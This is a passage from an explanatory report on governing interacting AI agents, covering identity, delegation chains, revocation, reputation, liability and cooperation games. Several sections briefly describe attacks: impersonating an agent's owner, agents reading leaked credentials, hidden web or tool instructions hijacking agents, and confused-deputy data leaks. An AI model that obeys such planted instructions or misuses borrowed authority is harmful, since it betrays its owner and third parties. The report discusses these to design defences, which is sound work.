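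By default, each owner's log covers only its own systems. A grocer can see why its agent made a bid but not why the rival's agent didn't. The warehouse sees both agents' bids but may need the grocers' logs to explain them. The parties can agree in advance on when they will open their logs and to whom. On the open web, there may be no such agreement and no one who sees enough of the agents' contacts to graph them.

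An owner also can't undo its agent's actions alone once they reach another company. If the agent has signed a contract with that company or sent it confidential data, the owner can only ask for cooperation or go to court. Holding important outgoing actions for a few minutes may therefore protect the grocery chain more than a better detector that raises the alarm after they have gone out.

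## How can an agent know whom it is dealing with and what that agent may do?

An agent that receives an offer from a stranger's agent needs to know who is accountable for the other agent and what that agent is allowed to do. The offer can't establish either, because any agent can claim to speak for anyone. In *Agents of Chaos*, one researcher impersonated an agent's owner by contacting the agent in a new private channel.

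Proof of who an agent is and what it may do has to come from agent infrastructure, the shared systems outside the agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without changing how anyone learns to drive. Agent infrastructure can tie an agent's actions to a person or company, shape how agents deal with others, and help people detect and undo harm.

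*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents identities of their own. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys, which work like a password that several programs use. If Maya gives her assistant her own password, a shop's records will show only that "Maya" placed an order, whether she or the assistant did it.

### What an identity refers to

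Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running copy, and the authority a principal has given that copy. If a thousand shoppers use the same assistant, there may be one model and one configuration but a thousand running copies and a thousand principals. A shop needs to know the principal to get paid, and the running copy to block one malfunctioning agent without blocking the other 999.

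Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each running copy of an agent. The ID could link the agent to a legal identity, as a number plate links a car to its registered owner. It could also link helper agents to the agent that started them, which would make it harder to hide a harmful job by splitting it among them. Certificates attached to the ID could state which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without a person's approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. But a certifier can vouch only for what can be checked, and nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule.

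### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Maya lets her assistant spend $200 on camping gear. The assistant starts a sub-agent to buy a tent and authorizes it to spend $120. The sub-agent and a shop's agent agree on a tent for $110.

The shop can check this chain if Maya, the assistant and the sub-agent each sign a digital record. Each signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The records could look like this:

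| | Maya's grant | Assistant's grant | Purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signer** | Maya | Assistant | Sub-agent |
| **Recipient** | Assistant's public key | Sub-agent's public key | The shop |
| **Purpose** | Camping gear | One tent | A specific tent, sent to Maya |
| **Limit** | $200 in total | $120 in total | $110 |
| **Expiry** | Friday evening | Thursday noon | Five minutes after signing |
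| **Further handovers** | One | None | None |
| **Reference** | Serial number | Serial number, link to Maya's grant | One-time number, link to assistant's grant |

The shop's agent can then run these checks with ordinary software, without having to judge whether the buyer seems honest:

1. Maya's signature matches a public key that her bank, or another party the shop trusts, has tied to her.
2. The key named in Maya's grant signed the assistant's grant, and the key named in the assistant's grant signed the order.
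3. Every limit stays the same or gets tighter. A tent is camping gear, $120 is less than $200, Thursday comes before Friday, and Maya allowed one handover.
4. The order fits the assistant's grant, and nobody has used its one-time number before.
5. Maya's payment provider confirms that both grants are still in force and that enough money is left, and it reserves $110.

The sub-agent should run similar checks on the shop's agent. It needs proof that this agent can commit the shop to the price and that the payment will go to the shop.

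Tying each grant of permission to a private key protects against theft. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, warns that many agents carry long-lived "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them. In the Hugging Face incident, agents could read working credentials on the message board. If those credentials had also required a private key, reading them would not have been enough to use them unless someone had posted the key too.

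*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. For instance, if several programs share the assistant's private key, the shop can't tell which of them authorised the sub-agent.

### How authority shrinks

OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting one online service act for a user at another, relies on the server that issues credentials to stop the sub-agent from raising its $120 limit back to $200. *AIP* (2026) explains that the holder of an OAuth credential can't narrow it, so the assistant would have to ask the server for a new one for each sub-agent. It also argues that this exchange leaves no record of the original chain of delegation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) disagrees, because the standard has a field for listing each party that has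 acted, but notes that such a list doesn't reduce anyone's authority.

Macaroons, a kind of credential introduced in 2014, let the holder add limits without asking anyone. They use a function *H* that turns a secret and a text into a code from which nobody can recover the secret. Maya's payment provider, which holds a secret *k*, gives the assistant the code

*s*₁ = *H*(*k*, "camping gear, $200").

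The assistant calculates

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "one tent, $120")

and gives the sub-agent *s*₂ and both texts, but not *s*₁. The provider can recalculate *s*₂ from *k* and the texts, and it approves a purchase only if it satisfies both. The sub-agent can add another limit in the same way. It can't remove the $120 limit, because it would need *s*₁.

However, anyone who knows *k* can also forge credentials. Macaroons therefore work well inside one company, but Maya's provider can't share *k* with every shop. The signatures in the table avoid this problem because a shop can check them without being able to produce them.

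Shrinking each grant still doesn't protect the total. The assistant could give two sub-agents $120 each. Both grants would pass the shop's third check, but together they allow $240 of spending. Someone has to keep a running total, so that the tent-buying sub-agent can spend at most

min(120 − *s*, 200 − *t*),

where *s* is what it has already spent and *t* is what all agents have spent under Maya's grant. If another sub-agent has bought a sleeping bag for $95, the limit for the tent is min(120, 105) = $105, and the provider should reject the $110 order.

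Two orders can also arrive at the same moment, each within the spending limit but together over it. The provider must therefore check the total and reserve the money in a single step. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that does this for limits on single purchases and on totals before issuing a single-use credential.

Spending is easy to add up, but other permissions can be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to read Maya's medical notes and write to shops can reveal the notes without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* points out that ordinary delegation standards don't restrict such combinations or account for what an agent has already done. A stricter system could stop the agent from writing to outsiders once it has opened the notes.

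### Withdrawing authority

If Maya changes her mind on Wednesday, she can let the grants expire by Friday evening or cancel her grant's serial number. Cancelling helps only if shops look up the number before they accept an order.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a system that stores delegations as a graph and gives an agent access only if an unbroken chain connects it to a user who has permission. The system consults the graph at every check instead of relying on a credential issued earlier, as *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) explains. If Maya deletes her link to the assistant, both the assistant and the sub-agent lose their authority at the next check. But the system has to be reachable for every purchase, and it works only within a single trust domain, whose members all accept the same authority. A shop outside that domain needs another way to check what an agent may do.

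Sometimes an agent serves more than one person. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that removes individual links in a chain of authorisation and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent chain supports it. If Maya's partner had also authorised the sub-agent, it could keep working for him.

The problem is harder when nobody has cancelled the grant. Suppose an attacker takes over the assistant on Wednesday, while the sub-agent's grant is valid until Thursday. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use. When the system accepts a warning about the assistant, it can restrict the sub-agent at once, without waiting for anyone to cancel the grant. However, false warnings can then interrupt legitimate work.

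### Shaping exchanges and undoing harm

If the shop has already been paid, cancelling the grant won't return the money. Chan and colleagues suggest building ways to reverse agents' actions, as banks do with fraudulent payments. Shops may resist, because they can't plan their stock if agents' orders are often reversed. Users may also supervise their agents less if mistakes cost them nothing. Insurance could reduce this problem by making Maya pay, say, the first $20 of each reversed purchase.

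Online shops can give AI agents a separate interface from the one human customers use. If a malicious instruction starts spreading from agent to agent, the shop can limit the damage by closing the agent interface while people continue to buy. Agents may ignore this interface if the ordinary website works just as well for them, so Chan and colleagues suggest making it more attractive, for example by allowing more requests per minute.

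Agents could also report incidents themselves. The shop's agent can see what the assistant has done to it, which the assistant's developer can't. Because agents can write false reports in large numbers, operators would have to filter these out, and could do so partly by requiring each report to come from an identified party. During the Hugging Face attack, a few agents considered alerting a human. A reporting channel would have given them a way to do so, though none of them looked for one.

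*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature than tools for identifying agents.

### What current protocols provide

The two central protocols for agent communication are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects them to one another. Both rely heavily on other standards to identify agents and set permissions. The table summarises how Otsuka and colleagues assessed four standards in April 2026.

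| Standard | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **OAuth 2.0** | Limited access for one service acting on a user's behalf | Chains of several agents, and permissions matched to an agent's abilities |
| **SPIFFE** | Short-lived proof of which running program is connecting | What that program may do |
| **MCP** | A common way to use tools, with support for a newer version of OAuth | Agent identity, by design |
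| **A2A** | Ways for agents to find one another, and signatures that reveal tampering | Decisions about identity and permissions |

The sub-agent could therefore use A2A to find and negotiate with the shop's agent, but the shop would still need other evidence that Maya had authorised the purchase. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain with several handovers.

Payment protocols are closer to what the shop needs. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed "mandate", which includes a code calculated from the contents of the transaction. Changing the contents changes the code, so an attacker can't turn an order for a $110 tent into one for a $110 gift card. The attacker might still submit the same mandate twice, so researchers have proposed an addition that makes each mandate work only once, even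 when many requests arrive together. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises the checkout, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants verify which agent they are dealing with.

Standards bodies are still working out how these parts should fit together. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asked for comments on applying existing identity standards to agents. The agency received more than 600 responses and published ten design principles in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these include giving each agent its own identity, keeping its access minimal and temporary, and recording its actions in a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

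Experts disagree about how much of an agent's identity system has to be new. NIST wants to build on existing identity standards, while Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents differ so much from people that their identity systems need designing from first principles. Maya's purchase mostly supports NIST, because signatures, expiry dates and spending limits are all familiar tools, though companies have not agreed on how to combine them. NIST considers consumer purchases harder to handle than agents' work within a company, because a shop doesn't control the buyer's agent and may be unable to distinguish it from a person. Otsuka and colleagues' case is stronger when it concerns how an agent will behave, since the same agent can respond differently to the same request.

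### Why agents need reputations

Maya's grant can prove that the sub-agent may pay for a tent, but the sub-agent still has to decide whether to believe the shop's claim that the tent is waterproof. Anthropic ran two experiments on how well agents decide whom to believe.

In one test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. In the routing task, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62% as the rate of lying increased, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

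The other experiment used the four-agent groups described earlier, in which facts known to only one member favoured the better option. Across 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time, while the other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time. In similar studies of people, members often kept such facts to themselves, or didn't press them once the group seemed to agree.

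Making agents more suspicious would help in the scout experiment but hurt in the group experiment. Suppose an agent has to choose between a south road, where traffic moves at 45 km/h, and a north road. Two honest scouts report 30 km/h on the north road, and a liar reports 90. A trusting agent averages the three reports, gets 50, and wrongly chooses the north road. A suspicious agent that gives half weight to any claim nobody else confirms calculates (30 + 30 + 45) / 2.5 = 42 and correctly chooses the south road.

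Now four such agents compare two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in Ann's favour, and each also knows a different fact in Ben's favour. If all the facts are equally important, Ben is better by 4 to 3. But each suspicious agent counts its own fact about Ben as 1 and each of the other agents' facts about him as ½. Ben's total is then 2.5 to Ann's 3, so all four choose Ann.

Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so better judgement can help with both problems. But judgement needs evidence, and Maya's sub-agent may deal with a shop only once, whereas the agent in the scout experiment could learn over several decisions who was lying. A reputation system would let the sub-agent use other buyers' experience and trust some sources more than others. The system should score claims by whether they later prove true, because rewarding agreement with the majority would penalise the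 agents whose private facts the group needs.

Reputation also gives agents' owners a reason to be honest. Suppose a shop earns $10 from an honest sale and $100 from taking the money and sending nothing. Cheating brings in $90 more, but if the shop then loses 15 later sales to bad reviews, it misses out on $150 and would have been better off being honest. Anthropic's experiments show why agents might need reputations, but they didn't test whether a reputation system would work.

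### Objections

Cheating becomes profitable again if the shop can reopen under another name for $5 and attract customers immediately. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. A marketplace can respond by tying each shop to a registered company, holding a $100 deposit to compensate cheated customers, or limiting newcomers to small orders. All three measures also burden honest newcomers.

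**Agents can be copied.** Otsuka and colleagues point out that nobody can ensure that only one copy of an agent exists unless it is tied to particular hardware. This is a smaller problem for spending, because a shared running total still stops ten copies of the sub-agent at a combined $120 if they use the same grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also describes systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials, so copying an agent doesn't copy them. Copying is a bigger problem for reputation, and an owner can also give a trusted agent new instructions without changing its name. Reputation should therefore attach mainly to the owner, who can't escape it by replacing the agent.

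**Identification threatens privacy.** A permanent ID could let companies track everything Maya's agents buy, and attackers could use a leak to work out which agents are worth targeting. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could also deter whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the legal identity and reveal it only when necessary, for example in a legal dispute. The shop would learn only that the agent acts for a real person. Maya could also use a different ID at each shop, but then shops couldn't warn one another about a dishonest buyer. A cheap purchase may not need a lasting ID if the payment is guaranteed, but a large loan probably does.

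**Whoever runs the registry gains power.** A company that controls agent IDs could charge high fees, exclude competitors or favour its own agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's summary, the British research agency ARIA wants agents to be able to make secure agreements without intermediaries, partly to preserve pluralism. But someone must still verify that a key belongs to Maya. If several registries competed, each would have less power, but they might also compete by checking less. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks, and one study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Competing registries would therefore need outside audits.

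**A valid identity doesn't prove that an agent is behaving well.** If hidden instructions on a web page hijack the sub-agent, its signatures will still pass every check. It could then buy a useless tent, but its credentials prevent it from spending more than $120, and Maya's bank can use them to identify which grant to cancel.

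## What can laws, standards and institutions require?

Credentials, logs and circuit breakers work only if people install them, and the companies best placed to do so may have little reason to pay for them. A law, a contract, a platform's terms or a technical standard can require a safeguard and establish who is responsible if it is missing. The reach of such a requirement depends on whether the agents have one owner, share rules or have no common authority. Reid and colleagues list the failures to expect in each of these settings and who could prevent them.

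### One owner

A company that owns every agent can apply nearly every control itself. Suppose a firm's reception agent is not allowed to open salary records, but it asks for the figures from the payroll agent, which has access. The payroll agent sends them, because language models rarely check whether an instruction is legitimate. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, and it also occurs in systems without AI agents. The firm can narrow permissions each time one agent hands work to another. It can also make the payroll agent check, when it opens the records, that someone with the right authority wants this done.

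An assistant that serves several employees can also mix up their information. For example, after summarising a redundancy plan for a manager, it might reveal the plan to an employee named in it who asks about next month's rota. Developers train most models on conversations with one user at a time, so the models can't reliably tell who may know what. In a test that Reid and colleagues cite, models summarising meetings leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even when explicitly told to protect it. The firm can give the assistant a separate working record for each person. It can also have the assistant use placeholders such as "employee 14", which ordinary software replaces with a name only if the recipient may see it.

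The owner can read its agents' reasoning only while models reason in ordinary language, which depends on how developers train them. Its risk assessors also lack a suitable way to approve general-purpose agents. They normally list everything a new system may do before approving it, which is impossible for these agents, so many never get past the trial stage. Reid and colleagues suggest that assessors could instead approve an agent's plans, or extend its duties as it builds up a record, as with an apprentice. But an employer can't hold an agent to account as it can an apprentice.

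### Shared rules

When several companies send agents to one marketplace, the marketplace's terms or a joint agreement can set out obligations, liability and how to settle disputes. The marketplace's software can enforce message formats and limits.

Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer could have made the agent check again, or required a person to approve large purchases. Once the seller has accepted, though, the buyer can't cancel the sale on its own. The marketplace can protect both sides by requiring the agents to confirm the terms in a standard form and allowing a cooling-off period before the deal takes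 effect.

Some failures can't be prevented by any individual participant. For example, if thousands of households let agents choose their electricity supplier and one supplier cuts its price slightly, the agents could all switch to it. It then raises its price to cope with the demand, and they all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which does the same. Each agent is serving its own household well. Only the platform they use can require a delay between decision and switch, or slow switching when it exceeds a set rate. A platform that earns a fee on each switch may not want to limit switching, and then only a regulator can require it to.

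Companies that want to share rules may also find that their agents rely on incompatible systems. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each supply tools for building agents, and Reid and colleagues report that no institution has clearly taken on making vendors' identity systems work together.

### No common authority

On the open web, agents at many companies may use the same free tool, such as a translation service that volunteers maintain. An attacker who hides instructions in the tool's replies can reach all of these agents, even if their owners have no dealings with one another. An owner can make its agent treat whatever a tool returns as information and never as an instruction. The tool's publisher can sign each release so that agents can check where it came from, and the operator of a directory that lists the tool can vet it and remove it. These measures are all voluntary, and nobody has authority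 over every publisher and directory.

One party can also use many agents to pose as many separate parties. When Moltbook, a social site for agents, had just over 1.5 million agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them. Running many agents is not an abuse in itself, but a dishonest seller could use them to praise its own goods. A rating system that knew who ran each agent could count all of one person's agents as a single voice. Rating systems can also look for suspicious clusters of accounts, as online shops do with fake reviews.

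Reid and colleagues identify several gaps that no existing body can close alone. For example, agents need an issuer of identities that everyone accepts. Websites had a similar problem with encryption certificates until Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing them automatically for free. A government-funded standards body might do the same for agents, but none has taken this on.

Nobody can halt a failure that spreads across several agent platforms. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, but agent platforms have no forum for agreeing on a joint stop, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted its customers' business. A legislature could remove this legal uncertainty with little downside by protecting operators from liability when they stop their systems in good faith during an emergency.

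### Five areas for action

The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo of September 2026 grew out of a workshop in Paris that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It sorts the work into five areas:

- **Identify:** standard IDs for agents, registries of models, and infrastructure for tracing actions to those who answer for them.
- **Evaluate:** tests and sandboxes that show how agents behave with other systems, including whether they fight, collude or give in to manipulation.
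- **Monitor:** continuous observation, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do.
- **Report:** ways to find and report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** liability rules, insurance and procurement standards that reward responsible behaviour.

Most of these measures depend on identifying agents. An insurer can't set a fair premium for an agent that may belong to someone else tomorrow, and an incident report is of little use if nobody can tell which agents took part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's earlier post *Cooperative AI and Governance* describes IDs and tools for tracking agents as possible preconditions for governing them.

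The memo also asks for shared terminology, which matters for any legal duty. For example, a rule on reporting "multi-agent incidents" has to make clear whether the term covers two office assistants overwriting each other's calendar entries. The rule also needs a threshold, such as a number of agents or the amount they may spend, below which the duty does not apply.

It is still an open question who should do all this. The topics listed in the announcement of the Cooperative AI Foundation's follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*, include who should act and how governments, industry and researchers should divide the work. The memo looks for lessons in financial markets, autonomous vehicles and legal systems. Financial markets are a good model for a marketplace with an operator and a list of members, but a weaker one for the open web, which has neither.

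Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* draws on the law of the sea instead, and suggests building on the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The comparison fits because ships also cross waters that no state owns. Each ship is registered in a country that must supervise it, so a victim of a collision knows which authority to approach. But some shipowners choose a country because it supervises lightly, and an agent's owner could change registries far more easily than a shipowner.

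### What official texts say

The Cooperative AI Foundation considers current governance frameworks ill-equipped for risks that arise between agents. The official texts largely support this view, because they assign duties to the maker or user of a system and cover interactions between systems in much less detail.

The EU's AI Act places binding obligations on "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. If three companies' agents cause harm together, each company may have duties for its own agent, but the Act has no separate role for the group. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) addresses interactions between AI systems more directly. Its safety chapter lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, though developers can use it to show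 that they comply with the Act. The code applies to model developers, who seldom know which other agents their models will interact with.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is a set of recommendations for organisations to limit risk through design, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. Reid and colleagues class it mainly as guidance on single agents, but draw on it for two measures on data exchange: labelling data with its origin as it passes between agents, and mapping which data crosses between organisations.

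They also class *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) as single-agent guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate released it with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Ignoring this advice isn't in itself illegal, but if a company's agent later causes harm, a court could treat the advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

The NIST principles for agent identity are relevant to interactions because they help one party recognise another. Such standards are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, notes that interactions between agents create additional risks, but it is a scientific assessment and creates no duties. Companies whose agents deal with one another therefore depend mostly on their contracts with each other and on general law.

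### When three companies cause one loss

Suppose a festival organiser has paid a wholesaler £30,000 for ice cream. The wholesaler's agent tells a cold store's agent and a haulier's agent that the goods must be "ready Friday". The cold store's agent has them moved to the loading dock at 6 a.m. The haulier's agent takes "Friday" to mean any time before midnight, so it switches the collection to a cheaper evening run. By evening the ice cream has melted.

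Each agent acted sensibly on what it knew, and any one of them could have prevented the loss. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its agent followed its instructions. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants in a shared system agree on the meaning of such terms in advance and name the authority that will settle disputes. They also recommend that each company sign the record of what its agents did. A signature commits the company to its account, though it doesn't prove that the account is true.

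Suppose a court finds the wholesaler 50% responsible (£15,000), the haulier 30% (£9,000) and the cold store 20% (£6,000). If each company owes only its own share and the haulier is bankrupt, the organiser gets £21,000. Many legal systems instead apply joint and several liability when several parties cause a single, indivisible harm. The organiser can then claim the full £30,000 from any of the three, and whoever pays has to recover the rest from the others. This protects the victim but can be hard on a company that bears little of the responsibility but can afford to pay the whole claim.

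The rule matters even more if nobody can find out who owns one of the agents. If each company owes only its own share, the organiser has to absorb the unidentified owner's share. Under joint and several liability, the identifiable companies have to pay it, so they have a reason to refuse to deal with anonymous agents.

Splitting the loss can also weaken the incentive to prevent it. If the accident has a 10% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is £3,000 a year. The haulier could prevent it for £1,000 a year by having its agent confirm every change of time. This costs less than the expected loss, but a haulier that expects to bear 30% of the loss saves only £900 a year and won't pay for it. The three companies can solve this by contract, for instance by making the haulier cover the whole loss whenever its agent changes a time without confirmation.

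### Insurance, procurement and incident reports

An insurer can pay the organiser's claim while the three companies are still arguing, then pursue whoever was at fault. It can also charge companies less if they keep proper records. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, already requires a log of every step in a chain of agents, and an insurer could make compliance a condition of cover.

Insurers have difficulty when many customers fail at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a £30,000 claim in a given year, expects to pay £300,000 a year. If the failures are independent, it will hardly ever face more than 25 claims, or £750,000. But if all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and £30 million one year in a hundred. It therefore has to know which models its customers use, and may cap what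 it will pay for a single flaw. The companies and their victims then bear any losses above the cap.

A large buyer can impose rules without waiting for a law. A hospital group or a government department could refuse to connect its systems to a supplier's agent unless the supplier keeps logs, joins shared tests and reports failures. Suppliers may then extend the same practices to other customers. These rules don't affect agents whose owners don't want to sell to that buyer. They can also favour big suppliers, since small ones may find it harder to meet different demands from each customer.

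Insurers and buyers could use incident reports to decide what to ask for, but Reid and colleagues find that real-world data on agent failures is scarce. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor record only harms that have become public, so they miss the more ordinary failures that companies discover and fix internally. Companies have little to gain by publishing these failures and fear for their reputations.

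Harm with several causes is especially easy to overlook. After the ice cream melts, the wholesaler records a refund, the cold store records an overstay at its dock, and the haulier records nothing because its lorry arrived on the agreed day. Neither entry looks like an AI incident. Unless a reporting scheme let the companies file under a common reference, such as the order number, it would count one accident as several or miss it. Confidentiality would encourage companies to report, but the public would learn less about which companies to avoid.

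### The Accountability Horizon

Dividing a loss between three companies assumes that a fair division exists. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some groups of people and AI agents it does not. They set four conditions for a fair way of assigning responsibility to individuals, and they count AI agents as individuals too:

1. **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
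2. **Foreseeability:** nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have given to the outcome when they acted.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one individual has more than a trivial share.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument is about feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. For example, a doctor acts on an AI system's advice, and the doctor's decisions then change that advice. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI agent two scores between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two scores, and Λ is the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop.

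They then argue that no member of the loop can foresee an outcome that depends on the whole loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability condition, nobody's share can exceed 1 − Λ either, so the shares of *n* members add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1. No fair division is therefore possible if

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

This limit is the "Accountability Horizon". In a loop of three, it is about 0.67.

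In one of their examples, a doctor and two AI systems form a loop with products of 0.255 and 0.175. Using the lower product, the shares can total up to 3 × (1 − 0.175) = 2.475, more than the 1 needed to assign all the responsibility. In an invented trading firm, Λ is 0.621 and the maximum total is 1.137. If the trading agents become somewhat more autonomous and Λ rises to 0.70, the maximum falls to 0.90, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight boards can't fix this unless the agents also become less autonomous. The theorem doesn't apply where there is no loop, as when officials review AI drafts but the drafting system doesn't react to them. It also doesn't cover the melted ice cream case, because no person was part of the exchange.

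The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a person would approve and what the agent chooses by itself, that the loop settles into one stable state, and that anyone who affects an outcome can foresee it to some degree, and vice versa. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but acknowledge that this confirms only that the model is consistent, not that it describes real deployments.

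The foreseeability condition is the weakest part. If a driver runs a red light with a 1% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone, the condition assigns him at most 1% of the responsibility and leaves the other 99% unassigned. This case involves no AI and no loop, so the conditions already rule out ordinary findings of negligence. The proof that a fair division exists below the horizon avoids the problem only by assuming that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 1.

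It is also doubtful that the members' autonomy makes the result of a loop unforeseeable. A member may be unable to predict the others' actions and still foresee the result, just as a theatre manager can't predict which door each visitor will leave by but can be nearly certain that the building will be empty by midnight.

Staying below the horizon also does little to help a victim. In the hospital example, the doctor can bear at most 82.5% of the responsibility, so at least 17.5% falls on software that can't pay damages.

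Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a group as a whole can be responsible, and they mention joint and several liability as a precedent. Employers must also pay for their employees' negligence, even if they could not have foreseen the particular accident. The argument is more useful as a list of options. Where loops of people and autonomous agents make outcomes hard to foresee, a legislature can limit the agents' autonomy, let some losses go uncompensated, or make somebody pay even for harm they could not have foreseen.

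### The case against new rules

The evidence for new rules is thin enough to justify avoiding detailed technical mandates for now. Most multi-agent systems still have one owner, and many of the failures were seen in laboratories. Rules written for today's agents may also suit next year's badly. A detailed rule on message formats, for example, could tie companies to a design that engineers would otherwise have dropped. Reporting duties are still worth considering, because evidence is scarce partly because companies don't have to share it.

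Existing law also covers a good deal. Contracts can allocate losses between known parties, and courts already divide blame among several wrongdoers. Reid and colleagues note that companies can extend familiar practices to agents, such as separating the power to propose a payment from the power to approve it. These measures may be nearly enough for a single owner, or for companies that choose their partners. But a contract doesn't bind strangers, and victims can't sue a defendant they can't identify. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and a rush of buying by agents can be over in minutes. New rules would be most useful where agents meet without a contract and where many companies have to stop at once. Competition law raises separate difficulties, because it has to decide when parallel conduct by pricing agents is unlawful.

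Compliance costs burden small firms most. A £20,000 audit takes 2% of revenue at a company that earns £1 million a year and 0.002% at one that earns £1 billion. Exempting small firms, the usual answer, could leave out a company with three employees that runs 10,000 agents. A threshold based on what the agents can do, such as how much they may spend in a day without a person's approval, would exempt a bakery with one ordering assistant and still cover the three-person company. Marketplaces could also bear part of the cost by providing logs, identities and test environments for all their sellers. Small sellers would then depend more on the marketplace, which might raise its fees or make it hard for them to take their records elsewhere.

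## How can agents be made to cooperate?

Laws and contracts can make companies answer for their agents, but the agents still have to reach good outcomes with one another. Developers can help by training or instructing them to behave differently. A platform or a group of owners can also change the game, which means the options, information and payoffs that the agents face. For example, a warehouse can charge a deposit for each booking, which works even on an agent that pursues only its owner's profit.

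### Four capacities

Dafoe and colleagues use small games to show when agents need each of the four capacities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Sometimes understanding the other agent is enough for cooperation. Suppose two researchers, Anna and Ben, are choosing between two problems. Anna wants to work on the first, preferably with Ben. Ben will work on either, as long as they work together. He will pick the first problem if he knows what Anna wants, but otherwise he may pick the second, and both will end up working alone.

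In other cases, agents know what everyone wants but still can't tell what the others will do. In the "stag hunt", two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone does worse than one who settles for hares. Each should hunt the stag only if the other will. Communication solves this, because if one hunter says they will hunt the stag and the other believes it, both have good reason to do so.

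Talk helps less when interests conflict. In the game of "chicken", two drivers race towards each other. If both swerve, each gets a payoff of 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, both get 0. Either driver can announce that he will go straight, but the other has a reason to pretend not to hear. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel has committed to going straight, because he can no longer swerve. The other driver's best response is then to swerve.

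A commitment can also depend on what others do. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, US states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have joined, so no state has to risk going first.

Institutions are the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape behaviour across many encounters. They range from an informal habit of refusing to share files with people who never share their own to a court that lets strangers make binding promises. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

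### A prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two delivery firms, A and B, have agents that decide each morning whether to share live traffic data. The data is useful to both firms, but collecting it costs money and sharing it helps a competitor. The table shows A's earnings, followed by B's.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | £3, £3 | £0, £5 |
| **A withholds** | £5, £0 | £1, £1 |

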